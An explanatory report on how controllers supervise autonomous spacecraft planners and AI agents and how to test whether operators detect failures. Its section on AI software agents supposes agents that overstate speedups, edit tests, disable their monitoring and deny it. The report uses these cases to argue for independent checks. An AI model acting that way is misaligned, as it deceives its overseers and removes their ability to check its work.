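*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the tools that people on the ground used to follow the Remote Agent program. One tool listed the program's messages, one per line. Another drew the plan as a set of timelines and coloured each activity to show whether it was waiting, running, finished or overdue. A diagram of the spacecraft's hardware used different colours for recoverable and permanent failures. The team also ran an identical planner on Earth, using the available telemetry, because the spacecraft's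 regular controllers were less comfortable with the planner than with the rest of the program.

Soon after the experiment began on 17 May, a graph of the planner's progress showed it backtracking much more often than in a ground test the day before. The team had thought the conditions were nearly identical. They later found that the spacecraft and the test computer held different files of target asteroids, so the planner in space had correctly solved a slightly different problem. Controllers can use a copy of the planner on the ground to explain a decision only if it has the same inputs. If the spacecraft sent a short identifier for each input file with every plan, controllers could check whether the inputs matched within minutes.

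At about seven the next morning, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. Its telemetry looked healthy, but the plan was no longer advancing. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces the fault to two parts of the program that were each waiting for the other. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this fault, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

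Controllers detected the fault because they knew which command should have come next. The program also sent regular messages to show that it was still running, but such messages, like a green beacon tone, are little help in judging whether the work is getting done. A more useful health report would include the last step completed and the deadline for the next one.

The Remote Agent reported changes rather than complete states, so each message could be understood only with the earlier ones. The timeline display could not handle missing messages, and during the flight it gave some wrong indications of how far the plan had progressed. The plain list of messages was more reliable because it marked the gaps.

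A similar loss occurred on board during a second run on 21 May, when a reading failed to reach the Remote Agent and left it with the wrong state for the ion engine. The error did no harm, and the team could not determine why the reading was lost. Bernard's group notes that repeating the readings periodically would have avoided the problem. Similarly, if the spacecraft periodically sent a complete snapshot of the plan, a wrong indication on the ground display could last only until the next snapshot.

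### How Perseverance's controllers check its schedule

NASA's Perseverance rover has scheduled its own activities on Mars since October 2023. Scientists and engineers still choose the activities and the times when each is allowed. The onboard planner decides when to start them, when to heat the motors and instruments, and when the rover should sleep. Previously, controllers fixed the times themselves and left generous margins. On the older Curiosity rover, activities took an average of 28 percent less time than predicted, which left much of the margin unused.

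The planner revises the schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends early or late, and at regular intervals. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 Martian days up to 25 September 2025, or about 16 a day. The schedule controllers approved in the morning may therefore be out of date within an hour.

Before sending a plan to the Mars 2020 rover, controllers run it through a ground scheduler that uses the same underlying algorithm as the rover. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that shows why an activity does not fit. The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed, so an earlier choice can leave no room for a later activity. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only part of the list to find the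 earliest point in the list at which the activity no longer fits. Because it halves the range of possible points each time, it needs about six runs for a list of 64 activities.

Crosscheck then compares the times that each constraint allows. It looks at single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three, until it finds the smallest set that conflicts. Suppose an hour-long observation has these constraints:

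| Constraint | Times allowed |
|---|---|
| Scientists' chosen window | 10:00–11:00 and 14:00–15:00 |
| Robotic arm is free | 10:00–11:00 and 16:00–17:00 |
| No conflicting radio contact | 14:00–15:00 and 16:00–17:00 |

Every pair of constraints has an hour in common, but no hour satisfies all three. This conflict would not be obvious from a list of the constraints, but Crosscheck would identify it. The scientists could resolve it by also allowing 16:00. In realistic plans, the smallest conflicting set never contained more than three constraints.

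Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck ranks earlier activities by the energy they used, so controllers can look for one to move. The 2020 version included activities from before the battery was last full, even though these could not have contributed to the shortage.

Mission planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. They could usually tell from its notes what to change, but some of its terms were unfamiliar, and they needed to know how the scheduler worked to understand everything on the screen. This feedback was informal and does not show how much time the explanations saved or how often people chose the wrong change.

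Other tools reconstruct the day's activities afterwards. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rover sends back a record of what it ran and a prediction for the rest of the schedule. One display shows how the schedule changed during the day. Another tool copies the original plan and replaces the planned times with the actual ones. Engineers model power use and start the next simulation from this "as-run" plan, because an outdated schedule would distort both.

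The simulator contains parts of the rover's real flight software but relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, so its schedule can differ from the rover's actual schedule on Mars. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first intended to simulate many possible days and change any plan that might turn out badly. They settled for simulating the most likely day because limits on the order and timing of activities usually make the rover's day predictable enough. Simulating one day is reasonable for a planner that can delay a drive but cannot decide to drill instead, though a probe that chooses its own targets would need the wider set of simulations.

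Hazelrig's group acknowledges that controllers still cannot see everything they need to. Workarounds in the heating software reduced the rover's margins without showing users, so the rover sometimes seemed to violate the laws of physics. The mission also had three power models that nobody had reconciled. Experienced operators expected the planner to save energy by grouping or delaying activities, but it normally starts each one as early as allowed. The team taught people to expect this and built a ground tool that finds more efficient times within the permitted windows.

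More detail on the screen might not have helped. Connell's group concluded that extra capabilities do not always improve software, because each one adds to operators' mental load. The mission also automated some heating adjustments that would have been tedious to make by hand, but the hidden margins show the risk of doing so. Controllers who cannot inspect an automatic adjustment when its result looks strange may mistake it for a fault, or mistake a fault for an adjustment.

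*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the mission also gave the planner more freedom in stages. In the first test on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. When regular use began, it could change the times of activities but not their order. Over 150 people took a training course, and for about six months planner specialists helped the teams that prepared plans and read telemetry.

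Between October 2023 and early 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, of which 25 related to the new system. Controllers found far more of these problems on the ground than on the rover, and none forced a return to the old method. This is good evidence that the system is safe to operate. It is weaker evidence of how well controllers detect anomalies, because the reports include only anomalies that somebody noticed.

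### A rehearsal with an imaginary probe

Castano and colleagues tested their proposed displays in a three-day rehearsal of the Triton mission. A member of the research team operated mock-ups of the displays for six participants, including two from the project who already knew the scenario. The participants set goals for a flyby, examined the results of 10,000 simulations and sent the plan. The researchers then introduced a camera reset that left time for only the less important of the original targets.

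The participants generally completed their tasks. To work out what had happened, they compared the telemetry with the simulated cases that most resembled it. One engineer thought these cases could also help fill in the planner's decisions when data were missing. This would help controllers form an explanation, but they should mark anything filled in this way as an inference, because a simulation contains only the faults that somebody put into it.

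Probabilities changed how the scientists negotiated. Adding one observation reduced the chance of getting another from almost 100 percent to 70 percent, and the scientist responsible for the second felt that the team had compromised it. Another scientist was annoyed to learn late in the process that the team had a 2 percent chance of getting all three desired observations, after a discussion in which they had assumed this was impossible. The researchers concluded that people should see some of the detailed simulations earlier.

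The rehearsal had no comparison group and no count of the faults people detected. The person playing the planner specialist was one of the two who knew the scenario. The rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that the displays would reveal a fault, though it is useful evidence that operators can work with goals and probabilities. Castano and colleagues report in their 2023 paper that a multi-day exercise, which also used mock-ups, "largely validated" the tools.

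### Showing actions, reasons and expected outcomes

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided transparency into three levels in 2014. The examples below apply these levels to a rover.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example | Independent check |
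|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | Goal, plan and progress | Drive began at 12:40, 20 minutes early | Current drawn by the wheel motors |
| Reasons | Evidence, constraints and rejected options | Imaging ended early; drilling rejected because the battery was low | Battery voltage and time of the last picture |
| Expected outcome | Prediction and its uncertainty | Arrival at 14:10, with an 80 percent chance of arriving by 14:40 | Position after the drive |

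A display that stops at the first level leaves the operator to guess the system's reasons, and many pilots lost track of their autopilot's mode this way. The display should show rejected options along with the reasons, because they may be the only sign that the system considered a fault and dismissed it.

Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people chose between two plans that software had proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and the software sometimes recommended the worse plan. As the display added reasons and then predictions, people became better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the software more. The added information did not increase their workload or slow their responses.

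More explanation can also make people less careful. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright and colleagues asked people to guide a convoy while software suggested route changes, which were right 66 percent of the time. People who saw the software's reasons performed better and were less likely to accept a bad suggestion than people who saw none. When the reasons included more detail, people performed worse and accepted suggestions uncritically more often. Transparency is therefore better measured by how well the information helps the operator tell a good decision from a bad one than by the amount of text.

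Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Transparency tended to help, but results varied with the task, the type of automation and how well the added information was built into the main display. The evidence was most promising for people who responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, and these benefits came without added workload. Approving a rover's plan is close to responding to a proposal, but watching a quiet spacecraft for hours is much less like either task.

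Higher trust in automation is not a benefit in itself. People's trust in the Daphne assistant did not follow its accuracy, and Buchner could not fully explain people's trust by where they looked. An experiment should therefore include wrong decisions by the automation and count how many of them people reject.

### What carries over from drones, ships and cars

Studies of vehicles on Earth can test more people, but their operators usually have seconds or minutes to respond. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues had people drive a simulated car that could brake by itself. People drove poorly when messages gave only the car's action, such as "The car is braking". They drove better when messages gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and they preferred these messages. They drove most safely when given both but also had more negative feelings, so people do not always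 perform best with the interface they like.

These drivers could see the road for themselves, but a remote assistant for a driverless car sees only what the car's cameras and sensors send. A stated reason such as "obstacle ahead" may therefore be the assistant's main evidence of an obstacle. The display should show the video or sensor reading behind the message next to it, because the assistant cannot catch a false detection otherwise.

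Crewless ships are a closer comparison because large vessels manoeuvre slowly. In later work, van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators understood the situation better when a collision-avoidance system displayed more of its reasoning. Navigators need this understanding to detect a bad manoeuvre, but measuring it does not show that they would intervene in time.

How much it helps to see a spacecraft's intended action depends on the signal delay. A controller can stop the action only if the spacecraft sends notice of it more than two one-way signal times plus the decision time in advance. At 200 million kilometres, a signal takes about 11 minutes each way, so a controller who needs ten minutes to decide must have about 32 minutes' notice. A 40-second warning of a thruster firing would help someone supervising a drone, but would reach the spacecraft's controllers more than ten minutes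 after the firing.

The experiments on judging proposals apply best to spacecraft, because controllers can review a simulated plan before they send it. The finding that giving reasons for an action helps people more than only describing it probably also applies to reading telemetry afterwards. Takeover times don't apply, because a distant spacecraft has to protect itself, with a safe mode that doesn't depend on the planner. Deep Space 1's team arranged for a single command, from the ground or from onboard fault-protection software, to disable the Remote Agent completely.

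### How many systems one person can supervise

A common estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. The number of systems one person can supervise is

1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time.

With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two minutes, one operator can supervise 1 + 10 ÷ 2 = 6 systems. But an operator who switches to a different system first has to work out what it has been doing. If this takes three minutes, each interaction lasts five minutes, and the operator can supervise only 1 + 10 ÷ 5 = 3 systems. A display that shortens those three minutes can therefore increase the number of systems as much as better automation can.

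Even three is an upper limit. Each system needs five minutes in every 15, so three systems leave the operator no time for an emergency. The formula also assumes that the systems need attention one at a time, but two may need it at once, and then one has to wait.

Cummings and P. J. Mitchell modelled these waits for drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost time when they did not realise that a drone needed help. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions, this effect reduced capacity by 20 percent. The percentages come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, but they show why an estimate that leaves out detection time is too optimistic.

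Satellites can have much longer neglect times. If each works alone for ten hours and then needs 20 minutes of attention, the formula gives 1 + 600 ÷ 20 = 31 satellites per controller. If the controller also needs 20 minutes to regain an understanding of each satellite, the number falls to 16. But satellites of the same design can develop the same software fault on the same day. If three of the 16 need help together, the third waits 80 minutes before anyone looks at it. A mission should therefore set its staffing by the number of simultaneous faults it must survive, and use the formula only for routine work.

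Signal delay adds interruptions. Diagnosing a fault may take four exchanges with a spacecraft, each with a 22-minute wait for the reply. The operator can attend to other spacecraft during the waits, but must rebuild their understanding of the fault each time they return to it. This would be quicker with a short on-screen note recording the question just sent and what each possible answer would mean.

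### AI software agents and their own reports

People who supervise AI software agents face many of the same problems at much shorter distances. An agent receives a goal, such as booking a trip or fixing a program, chooses its own steps, and reports when it finishes. The user may see a plan beforehand and a summary afterwards, but little of what the agent did in between.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary during execution. But people could easily trust a plan that only looked plausible. Asking users to approve a plan is therefore a weak safeguard unless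 the interface also shows something they can check it against, such as the departure time and price on the airline's own page.

An engineering team can check a plan thoroughly before a spacecraft carries it out. R&D World describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models planned a drive for Perseverance using orbital pictures and slope data. Before sending the commands, JPL engineers ran them through a simulation and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. They also refined the route through a narrow corridor after looking at ground-level pictures, which showed sand ripples more clearly. The simulation could test whether the commands suited the rover's software, but the ground-level pictures provided evidence about the terrain that the models had not used in their plan.

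A system's account of its own work is weak evidence because the same process produces both. If that process has wrong data, the account will repeat the error. During its second run, the Remote Agent had the wrong state for the ion engine, so any explanation based on that state would also have been wrong. An agent that writes its own summary can also omit failures or describe them too favourably.

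Suppose a manager asks an agent to speed up a program, and the agent reports that it now runs 40 percent faster. If the agent timed only the case that improved most, the average gain could be as low as 5 percent. The manager would learn this only by timing the other cases.

An agent's answers to direct questions could also be false. Suppose an agent treats a routine instruction as permission to switch off part of its monitoring, then denies having done so. The user cannot rely on the remaining monitoring to check the denial.

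Nobody should therefore use an agent's report as the only evidence for anything important. An interface can place each statement beside a measurement from a source that the agent does not control:

| Statement by the system | How it could mislead | Measurement to show beside it |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan running normally" | The program is running but the plan has stalled | Time of the last completed step and deadline for the next |
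| "No plumes detected" | The detector is badly set | A sample of rejected pictures |
| "Program repaired" | The agent changed the test instead of the program | Results from tests that the agent cannot edit |
| "Monitoring is active" | The agent has weakened it | Current settings, read by a separate system |

The separate record also needs protection, because a log that the agent can edit is not independent evidence of what the agent did. Where possible, the computer that carries out the commands should record them, and an agent should need a person's approval to change what that computer records. A spacecraft should send the command record, the sensor readings and the planner's explanation to the ground as separate items, each with its own timestamp, so that a controller can see when they disagree.

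Explanations are still useful because they show an operator where to look. Specific explanations are also easier to disprove. An operator can check "I skipped the observation because the battery was at 38 percent" against the battery's voltage, but cannot do the same with "I skipped the observation to protect the spacecraft." Designers should require specific explanations that include the value and time of each reading that led to the decision.

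## Testing whether operators detect failures with a given interface

Operators can overlook a measurement even when the interface places it beside the system's own report. To find out how often this happens, designers have to stage failures and count how many the operators notice.

Few such counts exist for real missions. Holden, Ezer and Vos reviewed the evidence for NASA in *Risk of Inadequate Human-Computer Interaction* and found that researchers had rarely studied computer interfaces in operational spaceflight. Without detailed performance data, they had to rely mostly on crew comments and accident reports. They were also concerned that ground controllers had masked interface problems by correcting astronauts' mistakes. NASA later merged this topic with four related ones, including automation and training. The 2021 successor to the review, *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration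 Architecture* by Gore, Vera and colleagues, still described the spaceflight evidence as lacking.

### Staging the faults

A test team should choose faults from the hazard list that guided the selection of telemetry. Obvious faults that trigger an alarm mainly test the alarm, so the team also needs faults that are silent, gradual or misleading, and some sessions with no fault at all. For a satellite, the set might look like this:

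| Type | What happens in the simulator | What operators see | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | A battery regulator switches off without a command | One switch position changes | Compare it with the last command and reconnect the battery |
| Gradual | A damaged cable leaks 2 amperes | Battery charge falls over several orbits but stays within limits | Switch off some equipment and look for the leak |
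| Hidden by automation | Friction grows in a reaction wheel | Pointing stays accurate while the wheel's motor draws more current | Plan to stop using the wheel |
| Misleading | A gyro stops and reads zero | The healthy gyro looks faulty | Check that each gyro is running before switching one off |
| No fault | The satellite performs a planned calibration | Unusual readings that soon return to normal | Leave the satellite alone |

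Someone outside the design team should choose some of the faults and keep them secret from the designers. Otherwise the test may include only faults that the display was built to show, as in the Georgia Tech experiment.

Operators then work through an ordinary session in the simulator, with their usual procedures, alarms, signal delays and gaps in contact. They should agree beforehand to a study in which faults may occur, but not know which sessions contain one. Instructors should not answer questions that nobody would answer on a real shift, or they may mask problems as ground controllers did for astronauts.

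The team should record detection, detection time, diagnosis and action separately. A single score for "fault resolved" would show that SOHO's controllers failed, but not that they misdiagnosed the fault.

Timing should start when the first evidence reaches the screen, since no display can reveal a fault earlier. The team also has to decide in advance what counts as detection. A reasonable standard is a spoken remark or log entry that identifies the odd reading. Opening the right page is not enough, because the operator may have done so by chance.

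### What each measure can miss

A high detection rate is easy to achieve if operators report faults constantly. The test therefore has to count false interventions, in which operators act against a fault that does not exist. Suppose operators with interface A detect 90 percent of faults but also report one in 40 percent of fault-free sessions. With interface B, the figures are 80 percent and 5 percent. Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity,

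*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false report rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Interface A scores 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and interface B scores 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48. Operators with interface B are better at telling faults from normal operation, even though they detect fewer of them. A mission might still choose interface A if checking a false report takes only a few minutes and a missed fault could destroy the spacecraft.

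Average detection time can make the worse display look better, because operators who never notice a fault have no detection time to include. Suppose five of ten operators notice a fault after two minutes with an old display, and the other five miss it. With a new display, five notice it after two minutes and five after eight. The average rises from two minutes to five, although the new display is better because all ten operators notice the fault. It is more useful to report the share of operators who detect the fault by a deadline. That deadline should leave enough time to diagnose the fault and for a command to reach the spacecraft before serious damage occurs.

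Researchers can also test what operators know at a given moment. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable time, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions. "Is gyro A running?" tests perception, "Why is the battery charge falling?" tests understanding, and "Will the charge stay above 60 percent until sunrise?" tests anticipation. The experimenter compares the answers with the actual state of the simulated spacecraft.

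SAGAT depends partly on memory, but controllers do not need to memorise a value they can find in two seconds. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem because the experimenter asks questions while the simulation continues and the screens remain visible, and records how quickly and accurately the operator answers. However, operators can put off a question until they are less busy, which makes the display look better than it is under pressure.

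Both methods can also alert the operator to the fault. An operator who has just been asked about gyro A will probably check it. Researchers should include questions about healthy equipment and measure unprompted detection in sessions without questions.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the current best practice. Much of the evidence comes from Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT. In her analysis, SAGAT revealed an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, while SPAM did so in 64 percent of the studies that used it. SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies. SAGAT did neither in 11 studies, though other reviewers warn that its pauses may affect performance.

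Scores on these questions are only weakly related to performance. Endsley's analysis found an average correlation of about 0.46 between situation awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that the analysis included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they used all 241 results from 38 of the papers, the correlation fell to 0.29. At that correlation, situation awareness accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in performance (0.29² ≈ 0.084). SAGAT and SPAM can help explain why people missed a fault, but testers still need to count the misses.

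A high workload rating may also explain why an operator missed a fault. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose in an experiment with people operating unmanned vehicles. A low rating is ambiguous, because an operator who has not noticed the fault has little to do.

Eye tracking, as in Buchner's experiments, can show whether an operator looked at a reading, but not whether they understood it. Some pilots studied by Sarter and Woods looked directly at a display without noticing that an indicator had disappeared.

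### Why preference and confidence cannot replace detection

People often prefer displays that make their work harder. In the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More*, Mary Hegarty's review of research shows that experienced weather forecasters, like lay people, tend to choose complicated maps with irrelevant details that make them harder to interpret. *Preference-Performance Dissociation in Golf Putting* cites a study in which computer professionals' preferences among interfaces for choosing groceries did not match how quickly they used them. Preference and performance did agree for the eight NASA operators who tried Mitchell's IMaC interface, but a reviewer can know whether they agree only by measuring performance.

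The evidence on confidence is more mixed. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, McAnally, Morris and Best (2017) showed ten novices eight symbols on a display like an air traffic controller's. After three seconds the screen went grey for a quarter of a second, then the symbols returned, sometimes with one changed. People detected about 76 percent of the changes, and their average confidence on those trials was about 83 percent. The difference was not statistically significant with ten people, so this experiment is evidence against the idea that people are always badly overconfident.

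However, the novices had to decide on every trial whether something had changed, whereas an operator who notices nothing unusual during a quiet shift may never consider whether they have missed a fault. McAnally's group also cites an earlier comparison in which people's questionnaire ratings of their own situation awareness were related to their confidence but not to their SAGAT scores.

Even when confidence is related to accuracy, it can be a poor guide to how many faults people miss. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people searched two images at a time and chose the one where they were more confident in their answer. They found 44 percent of the targets in the images they chose and 25 percent in the others, so they missed more than half the targets even where they were more confident.

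The layout of a display can also change how well people's confidence predicts their accuracy. *Effects of colour-coded compartmentalised syringe trays on anaesthetic drug error detection* compared colour-coded trays with conventional ones. People detected drug errors better with the colour-coded trays (*d′* of 2.28 against 1.50), and their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.70 against 0.45). If control-room displays behave the same way, operators' confidence will be least useful for evaluating the displays on which they are worst at detecting failures.

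Holden and colleagues warn that NASA takes an unnecessary risk when it accepts error-prone products because "highly confident users" consider them workable. Operators' opinions are still worth collecting, since operators may avoid a tool they dislike and can point out a confusing label or a slow page.

### How many people and faults to test

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials contain no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that fits a perfect result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

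*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If operators miss no failures in 30 trials, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095. The team therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 10 percent.

| Independent trials | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | Highest plausible miss rate after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
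| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A small test can show that a display is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. If four of six controllers miss a fault, the designers can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is at least 27 percent, and they can start work on a new version.

Ten trials by each of three controllers do not count as 30 independent trials, because each controller brings the same knowledge and habits to all ten. Suppose a quarter of controllers do not recognize a stopped gyro and always miss it, while the rest always detect it, so the true miss rate is 25 percent. Three randomly chosen controllers would have a 0.75³, or 42 percent, chance of detecting the failure in all 30 trials. If 30 randomly chosen controllers did one trial each, the chance would be 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600.

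A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If *ρ* is 0.3, the three controllers' 30 trials (10 each) count as about 30 ÷ 3.7 = 8 independent trials, and the true miss rate could be as high as about 31 percent even if they missed nothing. *ρ* cannot be estimated from a test with no misses, so the safest course is to count people instead of trials. Ten of the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed wrongly treated repeated measurements as independent.

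The team should also report the miss rate for each fault separately. If operators always detect five faults but miss a sixth 30 percent of the time, the overall miss rate is only 5 percent. That average would hide a serious problem if the sixth fault could end the mission.

Comparing two displays usually takes more people than testing one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20 to 10 percent, researchers need about 200 people for each display. Few missions have that many controllers. Instead, each controller can use both displays, with different faults of similar difficulty and half the controllers starting on each display. This design removes some of the variation between people, but a small study will still detect only large differences.

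### Making the test resemble a real shift

When test faults are frequent, operators come to expect them, so they check the screen more often and treat small oddities as suspicious. They also have little time to become bored, as in Mitchell's IMaC experiment. On the International Space Station, by contrast, critical malfunctions that required action by the crew or mission control have occurred about 1.7 times a year, according to Gore and colleagues. With three eight-hour shifts a day, that is about one in every 640 shifts. Minor faults are more common, but most shifts are still much quieter than a typical experiment.

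McAnally and colleagues found no difference in detection when changes occurred on 25 or 75 percent of trials. Each trial lasted only seconds, so changes were frequent even at the lower rate, and the experiment cannot show how well people detect a fault after months without one.

A more realistic test would put one fault, or none, into a full-length shift. The fault should often come after the first half hour, because Bainbridge expected people's attention to have declined by then. Researchers should analyse each person's first fault separately, because it is the only one that can truly surprise them. Thirty controllers working one eight-hour shift each would take 240 hours and produce at most 30 first-fault results. To save time, a team can compare early designs in short sessions and keep the long shifts for the final version. Long shifts are hard to replace if controllers will have to monitor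 the spacecraft through quiet nights.

The choice of participants also affects the result. Tests with students may overstate the benefit of a new display because students have not learned to read the old one quickly. Controllers who have used the old display for years may make the new one look worse than it is. Training everyone to the same standard on both displays reduces these biases. The final test should use certified controllers, including the least experienced person who might be on duty alone.

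The simulator has to match the spacecraft as it is now. After several years in space, a spacecraft may have a weaker battery, a failed sensor and new software, and operators who practise on the old version may learn to expect the wrong readings. SOHO's team had two simulators that gave different results for an upcoming manoeuvre. Before a test, engineers can enter a recent day's commands into the simulator and compare its output with that day's telemetry. They should also check that it reproduces safe mode's reduced telemetry and the loss of signal that may come with a fault. Replaying telemetry from past anomalies also helps, because simulated faults are often tidier than real ones. But a replay cannot respond to new commands, so it can test detection and diagnosis but not recovery.

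### What NASA requires

NASA (2026) sets requirements for testing interfaces with people in its *Spaceflight Human-System Standard*, which it last revised in July. Each human spaceflight programme must analyse the crew's tasks and possible errors, and must repeatedly test designs with people during development. The section on human performance sets these limits:

| What the team measures | Requirement |
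|---|---|
| Users' satisfaction | Average score of at least 85 out of 100 |
| Errors that could be catastrophic | None observed |
| Other errors by each user | At most 5 percent of the steps in a task |
| Other errors at each step | At most 10 percent of users |
| Mental workload on a ten-point scale | At most 3 in normal operation and 6 when systems are degraded |

The standard also requires systems to provide the situation awareness people need for their tasks and to help them regain it if they lose it. It lists SAGAT as one way to measure situation awareness but sets no minimum score. Its section on human performance sets no minimum rate for detecting failures. A programme can add one by defining the detection of each critical fault as a task, which then falls under the general requirement that people complete tasks accurately and on time.

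Without such a definition, an interface could meet the satisfaction requirement even if its users miss faults. The questionnaire has eight statements, including "I felt very confident using the system", and none is about noticing failures. Users who missed a silent fault could still give the interface a perfect score because they would not know they had missed it.

The limits on errors are closer to what a reviewer needs, but they apply only to errors observed in the test. An interface passes if ten people make no catastrophic errors, although the true error rate could be as high as 26 percent. The standard is more demanding after a failed test. If someone makes an error that could lead to a catastrophe, the team must find the cause, correct it to NASA's satisfaction and repeat the test. Teams should treat a missed critical fault the same way.

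The standard covers human spaceflight, so it does not automatically apply to a control room for a spacecraft without a crew. The team for such a mission can borrow the methods but has to write its own detection requirement. It might require that at least 59 different people be tested on a critical fault and that all of them detect it, which would limit the plausible miss rate to 5 percent. A team without access to that many qualified people should state the weaker limit it can support and add an alarm or automatic protection for that fault.

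### Evidence to request before accepting an interface

A reviewer should ask for:

- the hazard list, showing which reading reveals each hazard and which hazards the team tested
- the number of different people who faced each fault, how many detected it before the deadline, and the highest miss rate that fits the result
- the number of false interventions in sessions without a fault
- separate results for diagnosis and action, including every wrong diagnosis
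- the participants' experience and training, the length of the sessions and the number of faults in each
- a comparison of the simulator with recent telemetry, including the software versions used
- the cause of every missed critical fault, the change the team made and the result of the repeated test
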